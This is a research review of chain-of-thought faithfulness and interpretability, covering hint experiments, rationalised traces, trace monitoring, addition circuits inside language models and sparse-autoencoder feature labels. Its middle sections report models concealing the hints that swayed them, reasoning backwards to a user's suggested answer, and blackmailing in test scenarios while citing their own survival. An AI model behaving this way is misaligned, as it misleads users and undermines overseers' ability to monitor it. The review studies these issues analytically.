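The paper calls these results largely consistent with its main findings, but they contradict those findings in one important respect. The model did worse with swapped traces than with correct ones on all five kinds of maze, and worse than with no traces on four. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces lowered it slightly, so the difference there apparently came from the traces' content. However, the experiment used only one model, and on the most familiar mazes it did so well without traces that they could hardly help. The researchers suspect that it may have seen similar mazes in its original training.

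Kambhampati and colleagues also cite models that improved after training on maths solutions full of wrong operations, and Dualformer, a model that learned from A* traces with steps removed. Dualformer supports their position less strongly, because a trace with missing steps would fail the checker but is still about the right maze.

### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

With large models, researchers usually change the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". Because models sometimes change their answers by chance, the researchers compare how often the model switches to the hinted option with how often it switches to the others. If it switches to the hinted option more often, the hint had an effect, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

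Miles Turpin and colleagues used a similar method in 2023, before the current kind of reasoning model existed. For example, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that such features affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. This disproved the simplest account, in which the question leads to the trace and the trace alone leads to the answer, but it didn't show that the trace has no influence.

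In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested reasoning models by giving them hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had influenced them, mentioning it as little as 25% of the time. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on these experiments, points out that the models accepted hints more often when the hints were correct. Their own processing of the question therefore seems to have affected whether they followed a hint, so they were probably not just copying it.

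Models differ greatly in how often their traces mention a hint. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports a rate of 81.7% for the professor hint in QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, and 43.9% in Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model from the same company. The paper also penalizes a model for not mentioning a hint when its answer stayed the same. That seems too strict, because leaving out a hint that didn't change the answer doesn't mislead a reader about what caused it. *Lie to Me* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that faithfulness varies with the combination of model, task and type of reasoning.

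Which text people see also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. A keyword search can't distinguish a trace that relies on a hint from one that mentions it and rejects it, so the first figure may be too high. The gap still matters because, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the full traces of their main models.

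Hint tests are becoming harder to run. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. When a model ignores a hint, researchers have nothing to look for in its trace. The post still argues that the method mostly works.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the inference from these tests that a trace is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. It argues that this assumes the model's computation could be written out cleanly as a series of steps. A network computes a huge number of things for every token, so any readable text will leave out nearly all of them, but these omissions don't make a trace false.

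This is right about omissions in general, but a hint that changed the answer is an important detail. Someone who reads a trace that contains only arguments about the question will expect the model to give the same answer without the hint, and will often be wrong. Leaving out the hint can mislead a reader who wants to know what the answer depended on as much as a false statement would.

### Working backwards from an answer

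In a few cases, researchers have followed a hint through the network itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more interpretable approximation of the network and used it to trace which features contributed to a given token. They then checked the results by suppressing those features in the real model.

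In one prompt, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine, at least not directly, but it wrote a value beginning with 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, or 0.92 if it is in degrees. The researchers found that the model had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When they suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

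The researchers also gave the model a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. Its internal features showed it computing the square root of 64, which is 8. The researchers then changed the suggested answer in both prompts. The trace for the cosine problem always ended at the number the user suggested, while the model always reached the correct square root, despite some second-guessing on the way.

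In the square-root case, the steps in the trace match steps that led to the answer. In the cosine case, the trace is a rationalisation of an answer that came from somewhere else. A reader could not tell the two apart from the text alone, because both traces present a calculation that leads to a result. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the suggested answer, without access to the model's internals.

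The distinction applies to single steps as well as to whole traces. The model took 0.8 from the user's answer, but it may have used the number it had just written when it multiplied by 5. Someone could test this by replacing 0.8 with 0.6 in the trace and seeing whether the model continued with 3.

Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine case "motivated reasoning". Their evidence strongly supports the claim that the model worked backwards from the suggested number, but not the motive that the term implies. They say their method can't explain why the model used the hint at all, and mention sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, as one possible reason.

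When another prompt asked for the same cosine without suggesting an answer, the model claimed to use a calculator. It had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, so they think it guessed. But their method can miss things. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose these examples already suspecting what they would find. The examples show that a trace can rationalise an answer, but not how often this happens.

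### How an unmentioned hint takes effect

A hint can influence an answer in at least two ways. The model might select the hinted option at once and produce a trace that leads there, or the hint might affect many small choices along the way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Thought Branches*, using a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They found 40 questions on which a professor's hint at a wrong option made the model choose that option more often. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

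They then removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, they had it finish the trace 100 times and counted how often it reached the hinted answer. That share usually rose gradually as they added sentences, rather than jumping at any one sentence. Without the hint, the model mostly followed the reasoning in these sentences, so they can't have contained obvious mistakes. Hinted traces also contained the word "wait" 30% less often.

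Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint influences which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it goes back to check, and these effects accumulate. The trace is then unfaithful because it omits the hint, but the trace still helps produce the answer.

The experiment shows that the text of such a trace is enough to shift the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the hinted model had settled on its answer from the start. A one-sided argument for a fixed conclusion would also become more convincing with each sentence and would rarely contain the word "wait". Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by checking whether the hinted answer is already present in the activations before the trace begins.

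### Sentences that change the answer

Kambhampati and colleagues do not object to studying how traces help the model itself, and they mention *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) as an example. But *Thought Anchors* also bears on whether people can read traces, because its results show that what a sentence appears to do is related to its effect.

Bogdan and colleagues used ten maths problems that a small reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong trace for each. For every sentence in a trace, they had the model write 100 continuations starting just before the sentence and 100 starting just after it. They kept the continuations from before the sentence only if they began with a sentence that differed in meaning from the original, then compared their final answers with those of the continuations from after it. Unlike Levy and colleagues'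 deletions, this method leaves no gap in the trace, because the model writes a replacement sentence.

Sentences in which the model stated a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the answers more than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations. The calculations mattered less because they often followed predictably from the plan. If the model didn't write a calculation at one point, it usually wrote it a little later.

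In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the early steps of the trace pointed to 20. But the first 6 becomes 0110 in binary, and leading zeros don't count, so the answer is 19. In the 13th sentence of the trace, the model switched to converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that ended with the right answer rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits. The model then compared this with the earlier 20, rechecked the arithmetic and identified the leading zero as the mistake.

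Forcing the model to answer right after the 13th sentence doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. Yu and colleagues cut traces off after each token and forced an answer, so their test can make an early sentence seem unimportant even when it determines which calculation comes next.

Calling a sentence in these traces a "plan" was accurate in the relevant sense, since replacing the sentence tended to change what followed. The evidence is still thin. The main results come from one model and 20 traces, although Bogdan and colleagues also applied their methods to other reasoning models. A language model sorted the sentences into types by reading them. Two other methods, which measured how later sentences draw on earlier ones inside the network, agreed only weakly with the replacement method, with correlations of around 0.2. Averages for a type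 of sentence also don't show which particular plan mattered, and Du and colleagues found that capable models were poor at picking out the important steps from the text.

Researchers can also underestimate a trace's influence if they insert text that the model wouldn't have written. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model can threaten to reveal someone's secrets, and added sentences to its trace that expressed attitudes such as doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces made little difference to how often the model made the threat. The model often ignored or quickly overrode them, perhaps because they didn't fit what came before. When the researchers instead had the model generate many sentences at that point in the trace and chose one with the intended meaning, the threats in some cases stopped altogether.

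Some of the traces that led to blackmail included remarks about the model's own survival. Macar and colleagues found that the text of this stated reason had almost no effect, however they changed it. Even when they had the model rewrite the traces until no such remarks remained, it blackmailed about as often as before. But removing a remark doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it, so something in the scenario that prompted these remarks could still have influenced the decision by another route.

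### When a model needs its trace

When a hint names option (A), the model can favour that option in a single forward pass without writing anything about the hint. Hint experiments therefore test reasoning traces where the model depends on them least, but people who want to monitor AI systems care more about complicated behaviour.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends viewing a trace less as a narrative of the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. Its experiments gave models clues to questions they could not answer without them. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it was using one.

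A good reason to expect this is that a model can do only limited work in a single pass. To work out a complicated plan, it would have to write down intermediate results, so it couldn't leave the plan out of its trace without losing them. If this holds generally, a trace can be useful evidence even when it is a poor explanation. A monitor looking for a harmful plan needs the plan to appear in the text, but doesn't need to know everything else that influenced the model.

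In 2025, Tomek Korbak and a large group of researchers from many organisations urged AI developers to keep traces suitable for monitoring, which they called a "fragile" opportunity. Kambhampati and colleagues see this appeal as a sign that even supporters of monitoring realise traces may have no dependable meaning, and they recommend having independent programs or people check the answers instead. But even if developers could damage the connection between traces and a model's reasoning, that connection may still exist now. Checking answers also works better for a maths problem than for an agent, which may already have sent an email by the time anyone checks.

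The maze experiments expose a gap in the argument from necessity, because a model's need for its trace doesn't guarantee that it uses the readable content to reach its answer. Models with swapped traces depended on them heavily, with accuracy of only 10.0% without traces, yet the text contained nothing about the maze. METR's result avoids this problem for the clues it tested, because the monitor found the relevant information in the text. Other tasks, and newer models that can do more in a single pass, need separate tests. A monitor also has to understand the wording, which is sometimes unusual in the traces of commercial models.

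Monitoring single traces is least effective when a model can behave harmfully without explicit reasoning. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using the same résumé under names typical of Black or white men or women. Earlier work had shown that such names can affect a model's decisions, although ethnicity and gender almost never come up in the traces. The only reason given in a rejection trace might be that the candidate is overqualified, and that sentence did make the model more likely to reject people. By comparing thousands of traces, the researchers found that some influential sentences appeared more often with one name than with another, a pattern that can't be seen in a single trace.

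## Algorithms found inside models

A model can also answer without writing any reasoning, leaving no trace to read or change. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, can answer "What month is six months after August?" in a single forward pass. A person might count through the months, picture the year as a ring and look across it, or remember that August is month 8, add 6 and subtract 12. All three methods give February, so the answer alone doesn't show which of them, if any, describes the model's computation.

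Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, worked out much of how the model finds the month six months after August. It turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. A person who remembers that August is month 8 follows similar steps, but the model adds by a method that schools don't teach. Researchers first found this method in much smaller networks.

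### Adding by turning

Addition modulo 12 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 12, as on a clock, where six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network learned to add two numbers by placing each at an angle on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding the angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the remainder comes out automatically. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the sum of the two angles, so the right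 answer scores 1.

On any one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with the numbers wound around them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times respectively. An answer that is eight too high scores 0.998 on the circle with 14 windings, but about −0.99 on the circle with 35. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

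At first the network got its training examples right and nearly everything else wrong. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on new pairs rose steeply to almost 100%. Researchers call this "grokking", a word from a science fiction novel that means understanding something completely. Like DeepSeek's "aha moment", the word suggests sudden insight, but only the rise in test accuracy was sudden. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been developing gradually before the rise, which came while training was removing the memorised answers.

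Networks that represent numbers as points on circles can add them in different ways. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that start from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. They named this method "Pizza" and the one that Nanda's team had found "Clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing only the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit, but argues that all these circuits implement the same algorithm at a more abstract level.

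### A number as a set of positions

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar circles in three language models trained on ordinary text, including Llama 3.1 8B. The task was ordinary addition of numbers below 100. Each model represents a number by its positions on several circles and along a line on which numbers increase steadily. They call this shape a helix, because a point that circles while moving forward traces a spiral.

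Researchers tested whether models represent numbers as a helix by replacing a model's activations for a number with activations calculated from the helix alone. In GPT-J, this had about 86% of the effect of copying in the real activations. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the same activations, so the models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

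A circle's period is the number of positions on it. The circle with period 10 has one position for each last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models. Its account of the months research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, works through 6 + 8 on three circles. The last column of the table, added here, lists the numbers below 30 that are still possible after each circle.

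| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 |

The model computes these small sums in parallel. To add 6 and 8 on the circle with period 10, it moves eight places from 6, past 0 to 4, without carrying a 1 to a tens column. Circles with longer periods supply the tens. On the circle with period 20, for example, 14 has a different position from 4 and 24, which rules both of them out.

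The two smaller circles already rule out every number that the circle with period 10 rules out. A single circle with period 100 could in principle replace all the smaller ones, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would turn 14 into 13 or 15. Neighbours on the circle with period 2 are on opposite sides, so the small circles seem to make the result more precise.

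### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that Llama used base-ten addition to answer questions about months, such as which month is six months after August. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a ring, with December next to January, and small networks were known to add by rotation, so the natural guess was that Llama would start at August and move six places around the ring. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a circle with twelve positions would lead automatically from December to January.

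Llama does have a ring of months at the point where it processes the word "August". But it computes the answer at the end of the question, in layer 18, where the researchers found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They couldn't reliably find a ring of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

The researchers tested whether the model treats months as numbers by identifying the small part of the activations that carries the result and copying it between prompts. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should make the model print 14. This worked in more than 60% of cases, counting those in which the model printed a number 100 too high, and it never made the model print a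 month. Copying from questions whose sums were 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is September. So at this stage the model has computed the sum but has not yet converted it to a month.

The circles can explain the numbers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Since 100 is a multiple of all six periods, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months. We would not expect this mistake from any human method of adding months.

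Only 28 neurons (single computing units in the network), or about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18, do most of the adding there. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, accuracy fell from 81% to 37% on offsets of up to twelve months, and from 95% to 24% on ordinary sums. When they set all the other neurons in that part to zero instead, accuracy was still 78% on months and 86% on sums. Two of the 28 neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the right one, an effect that losing any step of schoolchildren's addition would not have.

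The model's ordinary mistakes are also evidence against the idea that it adds months by moving around a circle, since going past December should then be no harder than any other step. The model was right every time the starting month's number plus the number of months added was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was higher. Some of this gap arises because the questions went up to 24 months ahead. Among questions that added at most 12 months, the published figures imply that the model correctly answered 52 of the 78 that went past December, or about two thirds.

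In many of these errors, the model adds correctly but fails to turn the total into the right month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers copied the result from questions it had answered wrongly into an ordinary sum, the model printed the correct total (30 for the October question) in 63% of cases. The researchers didn't study how the model converts the total into a month.

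### How far the evidence goes

Copying a result between prompts shows that the model uses a number, but not that the number consists of positions on circles. To test this, Feucht and colleagues located the circles with ordinary sums and changed the positions while the model answered questions about months. For "four months after March", moving the position on every circle from 7 to 6 should change July to June. This worked on average, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls its explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

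The intervention worked well for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January", so other parts of the model evidently contribute to the answer. An intervention this strong could also produce effects that never occur when the model runs normally. Copying results between prompts avoids this problem because it uses activations the model produced, and switching neurons off avoids it because it adds nothing. The evidence that Llama adds months as numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the circles alone determine the sum.

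How the model numbers the days of the week is less clear. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums into questions about weekdays, the results made most sense if Monday counted as 5. When they changed the circles, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. These numberings may be connected, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 0 and 10 share a position on all three circles used for weekdays. The researchers don't claim to understand the numbering, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

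The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann call the mechanism "a truly general and reliable algorithm". They think it justifies trusting Llama on new examples as long as the model keeps using the algorithm and the algorithm controls the output. The results suggest that these conditions often fail. Accuracy fell from 81% to 19% when the researchers replaced their standard wording with a question about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth. Knowing that a model contains a good method for adding therefore doesn't tell us how often its answers will be right.

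### Base ten on circles

People can understand adding 6 and 8 by combining remainders on several circles, though hardly anyone does sums in their head this way. Goodfire compares the method to a residue number system, a known way of representing numbers by their remainders.

Yet the periods come from a human convention. Ten matters because people write numbers in base ten, not because of anything in the calendar, where twelve would be more convenient. Llama receives each number up to 999 as one token, so the digits of 14 aren't separate in its input. It presumably learned from the way people use numbers that 4, 14 and 24 have something in common.

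Some of the base-ten structure may come from the researchers' choices. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period 100 partly because our number system is base ten. Feucht and colleagues followed them in choosing 50 and 100, although the signal for large periods was spread over many neighbouring values. The smaller periods stood out more clearly, so the choice of the larger ones doesn't threaten the main result.

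People who write dates as numbers may well use Llama's strategy for months, turning August into 8, adding 6 and converting the result back, though Goodfire suspects that its readers don't. A human frame fits the model at this level, and it correctly predicts that a result from a question about months will work in a sum. The frame goes wrong only if "adds" leads us to expect columns and carrying. The idea of turning on a ring of months misled the researchers. People do sometimes picture the year that way, but much of the idea's appeal came from earlier discoveries about small networks, so technical frames need testing as much as human ones do.

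### Whether a model carries

Carrying becomes an issue again when numbers are too long for a single token. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. Schoolchildren start with the units, so they know each carry when they need it, but the model writes its answer from left to right and has to allow for a carry before it has written any of the digits the carry comes from.

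Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens digits add up to 14 and contribute 1.4 to the carry potential, while the units add up to 11 and contribute 0.11. The total, 1.51, rounds down to a carry of 1, so the answer starts with 6.

If the carry potential is 0.99, a small error in the estimate is enough to produce a false carry, which makes the digit one too high. At 0.5, the same error doesn't change the digit. The model's mistakes are indeed most common when the carry potential is close to a whole number. We wouldn't expect this pattern from someone who works out each carry exactly, column by column.

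"It carries" is therefore half right about Qwen, as it was about the binary adder. Something does the job of a carry, but the model seems to estimate it rather than compute it digit by digit. The researchers could read the carry potential from the model's last layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to choose the digit. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that it does.

### Reasoning through a diagnosis

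A human frame fits one case from Claude 3.5 Haiku more closely. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

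A doctor would infer pre-eclampsia from the symptoms and then recall its other signs. A model could give the same answer without representing any disease, if texts that mention these symptoms often go on to mention eyesight. Although the prompt didn't contain the word "pre-eclampsia", features that respond to discussions of the condition became active. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by features for blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features in turn activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, another possible explanation of the pain, were also active.

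The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features. The features for other signs of the disease switched off too, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. We would expect this change if the model reasoned as a doctor does, but not if it linked the listed symptoms directly to visual disturbances, because all the symptoms were still in the prompt. The researchers had named and grouped the features before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the result, although the names could still be inaccurate.

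This is one simple case with textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues' diagram covers only part of the computation. Many other medical features were active, and the model generally seems to use several rules of thumb in parallel, some of which make less medical sense than others.

The intervention also supports only part of what "differential diagnosis" means. It shows that a representation of the disease helped produce the question and that a rival diagnosis was available, but not that the model chose the question because the answer would help separate the two. The researchers had the same problem with another example, in which a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the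 model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

### Whether every algorithm looks strange up close

One could object that the circles prove little, because any algorithm looks strange when described in enough detail. A full account of a person adding 6 and 8 would describe cells and chemical signals, and nobody would conclude from it that the person wasn't adding.

The objection is right that strangeness isn't evidence of anything, since how strange a process looks depends partly on the tools people use to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that small transformers that multiply modulo a prime number do so by turning multiplication into addition. This produces a simple pattern, which is visible with a mathematical tool suited to multiplication. Earlier analyses had used a tool suited to addition, so they found no simple pattern and suggested that the networks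 multiply by a less interpretable method than the one they use for addition.

The trick works because every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7. For example, 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Engineers once multiplied in much the same way with slide rules, so a method that looked opaque can look almost traditional when it is described as adding exponents.

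*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the small network's algorithm, which represents numbers as rotations around a circle and combines them, from the sines and cosines that implement it. In Marr's terms, the rotations and carrying both belong to the algorithmic level, so it is fair to compare them. Queloz and Beckmann make the related point that purely mathematical descriptions of a network, though correct, apply equally to a model that uses a robust procedure and to one that uses a fragile shortcut.

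Researchers can also disagree about a model because they describe it at different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that language models add with the Clock algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded that the same three models have no definite algorithm, only many rules of thumb in individual neurons. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama seem to fit both descriptions. One is active only when both numbers are even, which looks like a rule of thumb. But the combined output of the neurons for each circle gives the correct position for the sum, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combines partial results to add 36 and 59.

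The research shows that Llama's steps for addition differ from the ones people teach and report, and that the model can go wrong in ways those steps wouldn't lead us to expect. It doesn't show that human brains add differently from Llama, because most adults remember that 6 + 8 is 14 and can't observe how their neurons retrieve it.

The opposite danger is that almost any human frame fits a system if we describe it vaguely enough. If "it diagnoses" meant only that Claude asks a sensible question, it would be true whatever happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues tested a more specific claim, that the model represents a disease on the way to its question. If "visual disturbances" had remained the model's top answer after they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, that would have been evidence against the claim.

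## Whether human names fit a model's internal features

Lindsey and colleagues could suppress "the pre-eclampsia features" only because someone had already decided that those features represented pre-eclampsia, and every such name is a hypothesis about what a feature represents. Millière and Rathkopf warn that research on a model's internals can itself project human categories onto the model. The risk is greatest when researchers choose what to look for and what to call it.

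### How a feature gets its name

A single number inside a network often helps to represent several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on the activations of the first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application to language models. The autoencoder turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the list 64 times as long as the original and allowed at most 32 nonzero entries per token. For a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, the list has 262,144 entries.

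*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a transformer trained on neural data, describes a version with three steps:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of activations and b is a fixed offset. The matrix W_enc computes how strongly x matches each unit's pattern. TopK keeps the k highest results and sets the others to zero. The matrix W_dec then combines the patterns of the remaining units into the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. If x were (3, 4) and x̂ were (3, 3), the loss would be 1. Other versions penalize activity instead of fixing the number of active units.

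The objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, whether or not people can name them. Researchers hope people will be able to name the parts because any one passage of text concerns only a few of the things a model can represent.

To name a unit, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the unit most. There are far too many units for people to label, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes a short description. Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and then to score them in a test called fuzzing. In this test, Llama used the description to decide whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the unit. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

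Human categories can distort the analysis at several points. Suppose a unit is labeled "weddings" because the passages that activate it most all describe weddings, but it is also weakly active on funerals, graduations and trials. "Formal ceremonies" would be a better label, though there may be no English phrase that covers exactly the right cases. The weak activations matter because they reach the later layers too. Researchers may also prefer to study and publish units with clear names, which makes the whole network look easier to name than it is. Finally, no unit represents the difference between x and x̂, so it gets no label, although the network may use it. Researchers can estimate how much this omission matters by replacing x with x̂ and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

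### Convincing labels

A label may depend on which texts the researchers happened to use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, a language model from 2018, a large set of sentences and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its last layer. These sentences seemed to share one simple concept, but the concepts that a neuron seemed to encode in different datasets were entirely unrelated, as *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) recounts. Every dataset has some sentences that activate a neuron most, and readers are good at finding something that those sentences share.

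Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for combinations of neurons, so it could also affect the units of an autoencoder. They suggest testing each label on several datasets. This catches labels that fit only one dataset, but not labels that fit every dataset for an uninteresting reason.

Heap and colleagues tested whether labels could score well on networks that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained new autoencoders on the randomized models. In the larger models, labels for the randomized versions scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word received new random input numbers every time it appeared.

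These labels can be correct. In a scrambled network, a word still has the same input numbers each time it appears, and random weights can preserve some of the differences between words. A unit may therefore respond only to the token "dog", which makes "the word dog" the right label for it, but this isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about dogs.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a unit that responds to a single token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if the units became more abstract. In scrambled models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The scores did not reflect this difference between the units.

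The paper was originally called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that title. The new title identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better. In the smallest models, the scores did separate trained networks from scrambled ones to some extent, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that parts a transformer already has can also get good scores.

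### When two explanations fit one network

Even researchers who test their explanations of a network by intervening on it may not arrive at a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence.

A tiny network shows how two descriptions can fit the same hidden units. Suppose the network controls a lamp with two switches, and the lamp should be on only when exactly one switch is up. One hidden unit is active when at least one switch is up, and another is active when both are. The network turns the lamp on if the first unit is active and the second isn't. We could say that it checks two separate facts, "at least one" and "both". We could also say that it counts the switches that are up and turns the lamp on when the count is one, since the number of active units always equals the number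 of switches that are up.

Copying the hidden units' activity from one run to another can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same result. Their predictions differ only when someone activates the second unit without the first. The counting explanation predicts that the lamp will then be on, but the lamp stays off. The network never enters this state by itself, so the difference may not matter to someone who wants to know how it normally works. For that purpose, "it counts" predicts just as well as the other explanation, much as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" fit the same observations in Quine's example. But "it counts" is a bad description for an engineer who needs to know what happens when the first unit breaks.

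### Names from the model's own vocabulary

A name for a feature is better supported if changing the feature has the effects we would expect from the name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this with names from the model's own vocabulary. The work comes from Anthropic and mainly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a slight change in the activations would affect the network's final list of numbers, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

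J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The table of rates of change, J, is called a Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns the final list into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The lens can also turn the activations at any point into a ranked list of words.

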